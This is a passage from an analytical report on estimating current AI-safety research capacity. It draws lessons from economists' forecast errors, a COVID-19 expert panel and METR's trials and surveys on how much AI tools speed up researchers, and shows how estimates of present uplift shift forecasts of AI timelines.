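| Interest rate on 10-year Treasury bonds | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

Estimates for the current quarter have the smallest error in every row. Four quarters ahead, the error is nearly five times as large for unemployment and six times as large for the interest rate, but only 27% larger for GDP growth.

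Much of this comes from data the economists had already seen. By the middle of the quarter, they knew the unemployment rate and the interest rate for its first month, but they had to infer GDP from other data because it has no official monthly figure. Stark also compared the economists with a simple model that extrapolates from past quarterly values. Their current-quarter error for unemployment was 40% smaller than the model's, but only 15% smaller after Stark gave the model the latest monthly figures too.

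For GDP growth, the economists beat the simple model by 19% in the current quarter, but were only about as accurate as the model when forecasting two or more quarters ahead. Doelp (2023) extended the comparison to 2017 in *Forecast Accuracy and Forecaster Disagreement in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* and found that the pattern depends on the variable. For housing investment, the survey's accuracy differed from a simple model's only at short horizons, while for GDP in current dollars it differed at every horizon.

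Doelp also tested whether disagreement among the economists affected the survey's accuracy relative to the model's. The effect was statistically significant in 56 of 144 tests, and in nearly all of these the survey's relative accuracy improved as disagreement rose. If this carries over to AI safety, wide disagreement among experts is not enough reason to drop a panel and extrapolate last year's headcount instead.

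### Where the Federal Reserve's advantage came from

The Federal Reserve's staff prepare a forecast, long known as the Greenbook, before each meeting of the committee that sets interest rates. These forecasts had a very good record in the 1980s and 1990s. One suggested reason was that the staff knew more about the present. They copy key steps of the government's calculation to estimate GDP before the government announces it, and they adjust for temporary events such as dock strikes and hurricanes.

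Faust and Wright (2007), in *Comparing Greenbook and Reduced Form Forecasts using a Large Realtime Dataset*, tested whether Federal Reserve staff forecast better than statistical models only because they judge the present better. They took 145 Greenbooks from 1980 to 2000, along with the data available on each date. They added the staff's estimate of the current quarter to the data, as if it were an official figure, and had the models forecast from there. If judging the present were the staff's only advantage, the models should now forecast as well as the staff.

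Once the models had the staff's estimate of GDP growth in the current quarter, even one that used only past growth roughly matched the staff's growth forecasts. For inflation, the staff's forecasts remained more accurate even when the models also received the staff's forecasts for the next three quarters. So the staff's advantage on growth came from knowing the current state of the economy, but they could also judge where inflation was heading.

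That advantage may not last. Chudik and Martínez García, in *Fed's forecasting edge ebbed prepandemic, persisted in downside inflation surprises*, compared forecasts of inflation over the next four quarters from 1980 to 2019. Fed staff did better than a survey of private forecasters in the early years, but the private forecasters generally did better from the early 2000s on. Over the whole period, the mean squared error was 1.63 for the staff, 1.58 for the private forecasters, and 1.54 for a simple average of the two.

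### Partial data and corrections

Economists therefore have some data about the current quarter before they estimate it, and they can later measure their error against a published figure and improve their methods.

Analysts of AI safety capacity have some public evidence to update on, such as new names on team pages, job advertisements and conference lists of accepted papers. But they get almost no feedback on whether their estimates are accurate. An expert who has overestimated OpenAI's safety staff by a factor of three for five years may never find out.

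Forecasters can also learn the wrong lesson from published figures, because governments revise GDP for years after the first announcement. The economists predicted the first announcement more accurately than the revised figures. For the current quarter, Stark reports an error of 1.40 points against the first announcement, 1.68 against the figures published one quarter later, and 1.92 against those available in 2010.

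The same could happen with seed questions about AI safety. An expert who follows Coefficient Giving's grants database closely may become good at predicting what it will include and omit next month. A good score would then reflect skill at predicting the database, and only indirectly knowledge of how much money the field has.

### The COVID-19 panel

In *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, McAndrew and Reich (2022) asked experts about both the present and the future of the epidemic in the United States. They invited 72 researchers who model infectious diseases, and 41 took part. The 13 weekly surveys ran from February to May 2020, and about 19 experts answered each one. The answers to 48 of the 73 questions later became known. McAndrew and Reich combined the experts' distributions in a linear pool with equal weights.

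At the start of each week, the experts forecast how many confirmed cases the country would have reported by Sunday. The pool's 90% range contained the true number in all 13 weeks. McAndrew and Reich take this as a sign that the ranges were perhaps too wide. The evidence is weak, because a perfectly calibrated pool would do the same about a quarter of the time if the weeks were independent.

The pool's median was 51% too low on average over the first four surveys. Over the other nine, the average difference was 2.5%, although overestimates and underestimates partly cancel in that figure. From 9 March the experts received weekly feedback on their earlier forecasts, which probably helped. The growth in cases also slowed during the spring, which would have made the later weeks easier to forecast.

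The experts did far worse on a question about the present. In seven surveys from 2 March to 27 April, they estimated how many people in the country had been infected, including those who had never been tested. The first three surveys asked for the percentage of infections that tests had confirmed, and the last four asked for the total number of infections. The pool's medians implied that tests had found between 6% and 16% of infections.

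A year later, researchers fitted new models to much better data. Three of four such models gave substantially higher totals, and some estimates suggested that tests might have found as few as 0.1% of infections. At that rate, 100 reported cases would imply 100,000 infections, compared with 1,000 at a detection rate of 10%. For early March, the later estimates were roughly 100 to 1,000 times the experts' totals, but by the end of April the two were much closer.

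The later estimates are quite uncertain, and no one will ever count the infections directly, as with the quantities in the World Health Organization's foodborne disease study. The exact size of the experts' error is therefore unknown, but a gap that large would be hard to explain by errors in the later models alone.

Comparing the experts with the models of the time would not have revealed the mistake, because the two agreed. Bedford, for example, estimated that there were between 10,000 and 40,000 infections and said the estimate could "easily be off 2-fold". McAndrew and Reich suggest that the experts may have relied on the early models. Those models used data from a country that was testing very few people. Similarly, if an AI safety panel's estimates cluster around the published total of 1,100 FTEs, the experts and the published count could all be missing the same people.

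### A good forecast and a bad nowcast

The same panel did better when it forecast how many COVID-19 deaths the country would report by the end of 2020. In five surveys from 16 March to 4 May, the pool's medians ran from 150,000 to a little over 250,000. The reported number, 336,802, was well above those medians but within every survey's range.

These ranges were very wide, with a lower limit of 6,000 in the first survey and an upper limit of 1.7 million two weeks later, but they were still useful. In mid-March, when the country had reported fewer than 100 deaths, the pooled probability of more than 250,000 deaths was about 45%. Two weeks later, a computer model that the federal government used predicted 81,000.

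The experts were better at forecasting deaths nine months ahead than at estimating infections on the day they answered. Hospitals and health departments were counting deaths, if imperfectly, and the experts only had to predict the reported number. To estimate infections, they had to guess how many cases the tests were missing, and they had almost no evidence for that.

Other experts sometimes gave narrower ranges. In April 2020, University of Cambridge researchers asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public about COVID infections, deaths and fatality rates by the end of the year. According to CIDRAP's *Experts' COVID predictions imperfect but better than public's*, the experts' 75% ranges contained the true value 44% of the time, and the public's did 12% of the time. The experts' median forecast for British deaths was 30,000, and the official toll was 75,346. Part of the contrast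 with the American panel arises because these ranges came from individuals, whose ranges are usually narrower than a linear pool's.

McAndrew and Reich's experts also forecast the daily number of cases in Georgia, Texas and Washington three to five weeks ahead, with and without a faster loosening of restrictions. Under the policy that McAndrew and Reich judged closer to what each state did, the median forecasts were off by 18%, 23% and 5%. Under the other policy, they differed from the actual numbers by 54% to 76%. The experts therefore expected policy to matter, but we can't check whether they were right about the size of the effect, because no state followed both policies. An expert who estimates how much safety research people would have done this year without AI tools faces the same problem.

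### Why weighting the COVID-19 experts didn't help

McAndrew and Reich compared each expert with an "unskilled forecaster", who spreads probability evenly between the lowest and highest values that any expert gave. On weekly cases, the median expert did worse than this baseline in each of the first five surveys but better in seven of the last eight. The pooled forecast was more reliable, ranking in the top half of individual forecasts on 36 of 44 questions.

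Although the results were uneven, weighting experts by performance made no significant difference to the quality of the pooled estimates compared with equal weights, because the experts who did well in one survey didn't consistently do well in others.

This seems to conflict with the record of the Classical Model, in which performance weights usually beat equal weights on held-back seeds. But in those studies, an expert typically answered all the seeds in one interview, while the COVID-19 experts answered over three months in which the epidemic, the data and the format of the questions changed. The COVID-19 study was also small, and McAndrew and Reich used a different scoring method. Their result is a reason to be careful with old scores in a field that changes quickly, but it doesn't refute performance weighting. An analyst who scored experts on AI safety grants in spring should probably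 score them again before using the weights in autumn.

No weighting could have been tested on the infection question either, because it had no agreed answer. Even if weights had improved the forecasts of reported cases, they might have favoured experts who were good at predicting how many cases testing would detect.

### Confidence about facts and about chance

Psychologists distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance. An estimate of the current headcount involves only epistemic uncertainty, while a forecast of next year's headcount involves both.

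People tend to be more confident when uncertainty seems epistemic. *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty* (Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen, 2017) cites a 1987 study in which participants claimed complete certainty on 25% of general-knowledge questions but only 1.3% of questions about upcoming basketball games. They were also more overconfident about general knowledge, as were participants in a 1982 study that compared general knowledge with future events. These comparisons are hard to interpret because the two sets of questions differed in subject as well as timing.

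Tannenbaum and colleagues therefore ran experiments that kept the subject constant. In one, 150 college basketball fans gave probabilities for the same 28 tournament games. Fans who thought the results were more knowable gave probabilities further from 50%, by about 3.7 percentage points for each step on a seven-point scale of knowability.

In another study, 199 people judged which of two American cities had been warmer. Their probabilities were on average 30 points away from 50% when the question was about the previous year's average temperature, and 25 points when it was about one randomly chosen day in that year. Some of the difference is sensible, since a single day can easily be unusual. But both questions were about the past, so the date alone can't explain it. People's confidence seems to depend on how large a part they think chance plays.

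A further experiment varied only the participants' state of mind. A hundred students predicted a series of Xs and Os, half with instructions to find a pattern and half with instructions to guess at a random sequence. All of them then gave probabilities for which cities would be warmer on a future date. Those who had looked for patterns gave probabilities about 3 percentage points further from 50% than the others did.

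More extreme answers were worse calibrated, but they discriminated better between what was true and what wasn't. The two effects roughly cancelled, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no reliable change in overall accuracy.

### Are people more overconfident about the present?

These results suggest that experts will be more overconfident about a current headcount than about a future one. The current number is already recorded in payroll files, so the question feels knowable, and experts may overlook the fact that they haven't seen those files.

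In all three experiments reported in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, people's distributions roughly matched how much the real quantities varied, but people didn't widen them enough to allow for their own ignorance of where the middle should be. For example, someone might know that summer temperatures in a foreign city vary by about 10 degrees from day to day, but have only a vague idea of the average. Today's headcount doesn't vary, so the width of an expert's range has to come entirely from their own ignorance, which people tend to underestimate.

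The prediction is plausible but not well tested. Tannenbaum and colleagues asked for the probability of one of two outcomes, and their participants were mostly sports fans, students and people recruited online. AI safety experts who give 90% ranges might behave differently. A direct test would randomly split a panel, ask one half to estimate current figures and the other half to forecast the same figures a year ahead, and compare how often each half's ranges contained the true values.

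Experts may also be more prone to this than other people. In two of the experiments by Tannenbaum and colleagues, seeing a question as knowable had a larger effect on participants who felt they knew the subject well. The researchers call this result tentative. If it holds for headcounts, the experts most at risk are those who know a company well enough to feel sure but have never seen its staff list.

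Reminding people of similar cases might help. Tannenbaum and colleagues asked 75 basketball fans for the chance that the Chicago Bulls would beat the Detroit Pistons on 21 March. Fans who read only about that game gave the Bulls a 72% chance on average, compared with 63% among fans who read that the teams would also meet on two other dates. Before asking for OpenAI's safety headcount, an analyst could remind experts that published estimates have been 15 and about 200. This would probably widen their ranges, but it could also pull their answers toward one of the two numbers. It would be safer to describe how far apart such estimates tend to be without giving any of them.

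### Splitting the error of a forecast

Anyone who forecasts next year's headcount has to start from some idea of today's, even if they never state it. Because headcounts grow by percentages, it is easiest to write this with logarithms:

log(headcount in a year) = log(headcount today) + log(growth factor)

A forecast's error is the error about today plus the error about growth. Suppose, with invented figures, that an expert's uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.35 for the log of today's headcount and 0.15 for the log of the growth factor, and follows a bell curve on the log scale. If the expert's median for today is 1,000 FTEs, the 90% range for today is about 560 to 1,780. If the expert expects growth of 26%, the 90% range for growth runs from a 2% fall to a 61% rise.

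If the two errors are independent, their squares add up, and the standard deviation of the one-year forecast is

√(0.35² + 0.15²) = 0.38

The forecast is 1,260 FTEs, with a 90% range of about 670 to 2,360. Relative to its median, this range is hardly wider than the range for today's headcount. About 84% of the variance in the forecast comes from uncertainty about the present headcount.

Perfect knowledge of next year's growth would reduce the forecast's standard deviation only from 0.38 to 0.35, while an exact count of today's staff would reduce it to 0.15. If that count were 1,000, the forecast's range would narrow to about 980 to 1,610.

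The unemployment rate is at the opposite extreme. Stark's errors were 0.12 points for the current quarter and 0.58 points four quarters ahead. If errors about the present and errors about later change were independent here too, errors about the present would account for only about 4% of the squared error four quarters ahead, so a better estimate of the current rate would hardly improve a forecast of next year's.

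An incomplete list can give a field's growth rate accurately even when it understates the field's size. Suppose a field grows from 900 people to 1,134, and a list misses a third of them both times. The list has 600 names and then 756. Both totals are far too low, but the growth rate of 26% is correct. This works only if the list misses the same share each time. If the second search is more thorough, as McAleese's was, some of the apparent growth will come from the better search.

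### When the two errors are related

The assumption of independence can fail in either direction:

| Correlation between the two errors | Standard deviation of the one-year forecast |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 |

A positive correlation would arise if an expert mistook researchers they had just learned of for researchers who had just joined the field. The expert would be right to raise the estimate for today, but might raise it too far and would also expect too much growth.

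A forecast can be more certain than an estimate of the present if current headcount and later hiring are negatively correlated. Suppose a company announces that it will have 200 safety staff by next December, and outsiders trust the announcement. They may not know whether it has 80 or 150 now, but the more it has, the fewer it needs to hire to reach 200. In the example, any correlation below about −0.21 makes next year's headcount less uncertain than today's.

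Errors in estimated growth matter more in longer forecasts. If the expert's growth errors are independent from year to year, they add as much uncertainty as there is about the present headcount after about five and a half years. If the expert is wrong about the growth rate by the same amount every year, they do so after a little over two years. The accuracy of a forecast for 2027 therefore depends mainly on the estimate for 2026, while the accuracy of one for 2036 may depend mainly on the estimate of growth.

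An analyst can ask for today's headcount and the growth rate in separate questions, and also ask whether a higher figure for one would change the other. When a company later publishes its headcount, the analyst can replace the headcount estimate and keep the growth rate.

### When a nowcast is easier than a forecast

A nowcast is easier to make when the definition is settled, some data about the period have already arrived, and estimators get regular corrections. Coefficient Giving's grants for the current quarter come close to meeting these conditions, because some are already public and the database will eventually show most of the rest. Forecasting next year's grants also requires predicting decisions that the donors haven't made yet.

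A nowcast of a company's safety headcount is only slightly easier than a forecast. The expert doesn't have to guess next year's hiring, but most of the uncertainty is about the current staff and how they spend their time. Research progress is even harder to estimate. As with the COVID-19 infections, experts see only some of its effects and receive no correction, but they also don't agree on what they are trying to measure, as they did with infections.

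### What a forecasting record shows

A good forecasting record is some evidence of skill at nowcasting, and it is stronger evidence when the forecasters had to estimate the present themselves. The Federal Reserve staff had to estimate the current quarter before they could forecast the next, and their advantage over the models on GDP growth was in this estimate. Their record on growth is therefore good evidence that they could judge the present. In most surveys about AI, the organizers supply the current figure, so a good score shows that someone can predict change from a known starting point.

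Even experts with a record of estimating present quantities well may do worse on one that nobody publishes. McAndrew and Reich's experts soon predicted reported cases well, but in the same weeks they may have missed most of the infections. A forecasting record shows that someone can express doubt in numbers and revise an estimate when new data arrive. Those habits should help in estimating a company's headcount, but the person still needs information about the company.

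An analyst can test skill at estimating the present separately from skill at forecasting change by asking for both a current and a future value without supplying a baseline. Suppose a funder's grants turn out to be $80 million this quarter and $120 million next quarter. Expert C estimated $60 million and $90 million, and expert D estimated $80 million and $90 million. A forecasting tournament would give them the same score because both predicted $90 million for next quarter. But C's forecast was too low only because C underestimated current grants, since C correctly expected 50% growth. D knew the current figure but expected growth of only 12.5%. D is the better expert to ask about the funder's current grants, although the analyst would need many such questions to be sure that either result was more than luck.

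## Self-reported research speed-up tested by experiment

A headcount gives a researcher with excellent AI tools the same weight as one with none. If AI makes everyone twice as productive, the 604 technical FTEs that McAleese counted for 2025 do as much work as 1,208 without AI. Researchers call this productivity multiplier uplift. An uplift of 1 means no effect, and one below 1 means AI slows people down. Estimates from the past year or so range from 1.04 to 4, which would make McAleese's 604 FTEs equivalent to between about 630 and 2,400 without AI.

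Hardly any of these estimates are specifically about safety researchers. They are still useful here because uplift is a rare case where people estimated a present quantity and an experiment then measured it. METR knows of only one study, its own, that did both with the same people and the same measure.

### Wrong about the direction

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, on large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for it. They completed 246 tasks of about two hours each. When they could use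 AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Counts of lines of code or finished changes, which some studies use, can rise even if no more work gets done, because AI may write longer code and people may split one job into several. Defining the tasks before randomization avoids this problem.

The uplifts in this table are 1 divided by the time with AI as a share of the time without it.

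| Estimate | Change in time when AI is allowed | Equivalent uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | −38% | 1.61 |
| Economics experts' prediction | −39% | 1.64 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers' belief after the study | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84 |

METR (2026) reports a confidence interval of +2% to +39% for the measured slowdown. Even if tasks took only 2% longer, the low end of that interval, the developers' belief was off by 22 percentage points and wrong about the direction.

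The outside experts did worse, even though they had a detailed description of the study and an incentive to be accurate. METR offered each expert $50 minus $50 times the square of their error, measured as an uplift. This rule rewards an honest best guess but barely penalizes a bad one. An expert with an error of 0.1 would lose 50 cents, and one who gave the economists' typical answer would still earn about $18.

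Developers also reported the hours that METR used to measure the effect. They could say how long a task had taken, but they misjudged how long it would have taken under the other condition, which they hadn't tried for that task.

The slowdown finding is now dated, because the tools have improved a great deal since. The developers also knew their projects so well that AI may have had little to add. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown, found evidence that five contributed, and warned against applying the result to other settings. The finding about self-reports may hold for longer, because a better coding tool does not obviously help users estimate how long their work would have taken without it.

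### Developers who refused to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and called them an unreliable signal. Tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the 47 new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). These figures correspond to uplifts of 1.22 and 1.04, and both intervals include no effect.

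The true effect was probably larger. Some developers declined to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

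Leaving even a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand, and AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 90% on the other three. Over all ten tasks, AI cuts the total from 100 hours to 69.5, a saving of about 30%. If the developer leaves out the three tasks where AI helps most, the measured saving is 5%.

The recorded hours also became less reliable, because developers who let an AI agent work on one task while they did something else found it hard to say how much time the task had taken.

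A newer design avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI and varying the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. To get Fable 5's speed-up over working without AI, an analyst would have to multiply 1.8 by Opus 4.6's speed-up on the same task. If that was 1.2, the total is about 2.2, and if it was 2, the total is 3.6. The design measures the gain between the two models well, but someone still has to estimate the older model's speed-up over no AI. The task also has a clear score, which many research problems lack.

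### Faster work and more valuable work

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. The median answer was that AI made them 3 times as fast. But when METR asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times.

Both answers can be right. Suppose a researcher used to spend a 40-hour week on experiments, and AI cuts that to 20 hours. No other experiments are ready, so the researcher spends the remaining 20 hours using AI to build charts and small tools. These would have taken 100 hours without AI, but they are worth only as much as 10 hours of experiments.

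- Doing the whole week's work by hand would have taken 140 hours, so the speed uplift is 3.5.
- On the experiments alone, the speed uplift is 2.
- The value of the week's work has risen from 40 hours' worth of experiments to 50, so the value uplift is 1.25.

METR guesses that people who answer Anthropic's internal surveys may have something like the 3.5 figure in mind, because they think of everything they now do with AI, including work they would otherwise have skipped. Research capacity depends on the 1.25 figure. Value is also harder to judge than speed, because people can answer part of the question about speed by checking how long the work took.

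Records of work have the same problem. METR analysed 5,305 transcripts from January 2026 of seven of its technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work without AI, and METR divided this estimate by the time the staff had spent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on uplift. In a small sample from one staff member, about 47% of the estimated time was for work that the person wouldn't have done without AI.

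The staff members who estimated their own time savings all gave lower figures than this method did. Self-reports of uplift are therefore not always higher than other measures. However, this method's figures were probably too high, since the language model guessed longer times than people did in most of 34 test cases.

Epoch AI applied a similar method to 41 of the main contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the second quarter of 2026, the work done on 8% of their contributing days would have taken an engineer more than 24 hours without AI. No one can do that much in a day by hand, so some uplift is very likely, provided the time estimates are roughly right. But three models made the estimates, and for the typical change to the code, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI also treats its result as an upper limit, because without AI the engineers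 would have built less or built something different.

### Checking the survey's answers

METR asked people three questions about value: how many months they would have needed without AI to produce the value they produced last month, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. Someone who answers "two months" to the months question should answer "half" to the fraction question. The answers were moderately correlated, but METR found an unexpected and meaningful gap between the months and the fractions.

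METR also gave points for suspicious answers, such as saying that AI raised speed but lowered value, and removed the 10 of 359 respondents with more than five points. Only about a third of respondents had no suspicious answers. The most common problem was an impossible division of working time.

Consistent answers can still be wrong. The developers in the 2025 trial forecast a 24% time saving and later reported a 20% saving, but they had lost time. METR therefore also compared some answers with the work itself. Seven people had given a value uplift of at least 10 on two or more questions. METR could see public results from two of them and is confident that both overstated the change. Two others made claims that didn't fit what METR knows about AI agents. One seemed to have agents doing a great deal of productive work, though METR thought this increased the quantity of work more than its value.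 The other two gave too little information to judge.

The sample is another weakness. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, though the rate was much higher among its own staff and their contacts. If people enthusiastic about AI tools were more willing to answer a long survey about them, the medians are too high.

METR's own staff reported the lowest value gains of any group. They know the 2025 result well and may have corrected for it, or overcorrected. They may also do work that AI helps with less. METR leans weakly towards thinking their answers are closer to the truth. This group is the most relevant in the survey to AI safety, since METR does safety research. If their gains are lower because AI helps less with their work, that would mean safety researchers gain less than programmers do.

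METR recommends that companies define value carefully and ask managers or productivity specialists rather than individual workers. Managers see a team's results and decide what to spend on tools, so their answers may be better grounded, though this is untested. In the 2025 trial, the economists and machine-learning experts were less close to the work than the developers, and their answers were less accurate. Managers have both distance from the work and knowledge of it, but those at companies that sell AI may also have a motive to report a high figure.

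Another option is to ask what people would give up to keep their AI tools. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep them for that month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because the employer gets most of the benefit of faster work. It suggests making the choice real by taking away some respondents' AI tools for a month.

### The companies' estimates

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports an April 2026 survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated their uplift at 4 (geometric mean). The three belong to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the plan for minimum shares of safety compute. They think the staff are probably biased upwards. Kokotajlo's own median for coding uplift at the leading companies in August was 2, with a lower limit of about 1.04. He based this partly on METR's second trial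 and partly on a colleague's private estimate of 1.7 for all AI research work.

In May, METR (2026) argued that Anthropic's earlier 16-person staff survey provided little information about risk because of the small sample, the coarse questions, the framing, and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, for which METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning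 because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

| Source | What the number describes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| METR's second trial, new developers | Speed on the tasks they submitted | 1.04 |
| METR's second trial, returning developers | Speed on the tasks they submitted | 1.22 |
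| METR's survey, early 2026 | Value of work | 1.4 to 2 |
| METR's survey, early 2026 | Speed | 3 |
| Anthropic's staff, April 2026 | Their own uplift | 4 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Coding speed at leading AI companies | 2 |
| METR's assessment, October 2026 | Pace of improvement in Anthropic's models, from all causes | About 2 |

The last row measures something different from the others. A company's progress depends on compute as well as people, so doubling what its researchers can do in a day doesn't double the pace. If the pace grows with the square root of researchers' output when compute stays the same, an average uplift of 4 would double the pace, and the staff survey and METR's assessment would agree. The square root is only an assumption, and a different rule would make them conflict.

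In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude from METR's assessment that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. They stress that this is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Under the square-root rule, employees would have to be about 2.9 times as productive to speed up progress that much.

Coding is also only part of research. Kwa, a METR researcher who says some colleagues disagree, argues that a large rise in code output implies a much smaller uplift for researchers. If someone spends half their time on code and AI makes that half eight times as fast, the same work takes 0.5 + 0.0625 of the original time, an uplift of about 1.8 times. Even infinitely fast coding would give an uplift of only 2 times unless AI also helped with the other half.

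How a company words its estimate can matter as much as the number. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic publicly described a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version that METR read, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the speed-up might plausibly have passed 2. Readers of the public statement could easily have thought the factor was 1.3. The factor matters to Anthropic because its safety policy defines a threshold at twice the earlier pace of progress, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. Analysts should ask for the number and its range, rather than asking only whether it is above or below a threshold that has consequences for the respondent.

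OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) reports that coding agents are speeding up the company's research but still perform unevenly. It measures the research's inputs, process and outputs separately. Its output measures include lines of code changed, the number of research experiments and a capability index. Lines of code have the weakness that METR's first trial was designed to avoid, and the number of experiments can rise without the experiments becoming more informative. The index is closest to what METR measured at Anthropic, but it too reflects compute as well as researchers' work.

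Google DeepMind's October report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI is automating some parts of the work, though people are still involved. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, said that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

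Kavukcuoglu may have been exaggerating, or the situation may have changed between the two statements. Both statements could also be true. If research gets harder every year, the lab may need more and more help from AI to keep a steady pace. The report compares current progress with past progress, while Kavukcuoglu may have been comparing it with what the lab would achieve today without AI. METR's assessment of Anthropic had to connect the same two comparisons, and it did so with a figure of 80% that a few people arrived at by judgment.

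### From an uplift to a date

The starting figure has large consequences in forecasts. In August, Lifland and colleagues described a simple model in which uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's median doubling time was five months. The model predicts when coding uplift will reach 20, Kokotajlo's estimate of the point at which a leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The waiting time in months is

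5 × log₂(19 ÷ (present uplift − 1))

| Present uplift | Uplift minus 1 | Doublings needed to reach 19 | Months | Date, counting from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 1 | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |

Each doubling of uplift minus 1 shifts the formula's date by five months, so the difference between 1.2 and 1.4 matters as much as the difference between 2 and 3. People who agree about the rate of growth can therefore disagree about the date by 20 months because their estimates of current uplift differ. The formula gives no date if uplift is 1 or below, and METR's 2025 trial measured 0.84.

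The doubling time also comes partly from self-reports. The uplift reported in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the later survey coincided with an unusually strong model, and Kokotajlo raised it to five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who expect slower growth. At 3.5 months, the wait from an uplift of 2 would be 15 months instead of 21.

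Lifland and colleagues argue that even if staff overestimate their uplift, the growth rate is about right as long as the bias hasn't grown much. That holds if staff always overstate uplift minus 1 by the same factor. But if they overstate the whole uplift by a constant 20%, the true figures would be about 1.04 and 3.33, and uplift minus 1 would have doubled every 1.2 months rather than every two. Even a small constant bias can badly distort the growth rate when the starting uplift is close to 1.

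The workers in METR's survey expected much slower growth. Their median estimate of value uplift was 1.3 for March 2025, made in hindsight, and 2 for March 2026, so uplift minus 1 had doubled about every seven months. Their median prediction for March 2027 was only 2.5, whereas a five-month doubling time would give 6.3. Part of the difference may come from asking about value rather than coding speed, but respondents evidently didn't think of their uplift as growing exponentially.

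In November, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts much earlier, mainly because of METR's new estimate of how much AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic. The estimate covered only that company, and most of the evidence for it was redacted. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's full model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human researchers would arrive before 2029. The whole group now expects it in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

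### What carries over to headcounts and budgets

The most useful lesson for a headcount is to ask people what they did and leave the comparison to the analyst. The developers' records of their hours were good enough to reveal the slowdown, which their own estimates of the time AI saved them had missed. A manager should similarly find it easier to say how many hours a team spent on safety research last month than how much its "safety effort" has grown. A survey of grants should ask what a funder paid out and when, rather than whether funding feels more generous.

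Unless the wording prevents it, respondents tend to answer the easier question, giving speed instead of value, or the number of people who work on safety instead of FTEs. METR's 2% response rate also suggests that a survey of safety researchers could easily miss the busy company staff whom existing lists already miss.

Developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed by 40 percentage points, but that figure shouldn't be used to correct headcount estimates. Experts who are wrong about a headcount mainly lack access to payroll records, which would settle most of the uncertainty. No record exists of how a developer's week would have gone without AI. Experiments can supply one, but only while developers are still willing to work without AI, and their memories of doing so will also fade.

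Some questions about money do have this counterfactual form, such as how much refusal training a company would have paid for if it had cared only about sales, or how much research would have gone ahead without a particular grant. The answers deserve about as much trust as the developers' estimates of their own speed-up, even when they come from the person who approved the spending.

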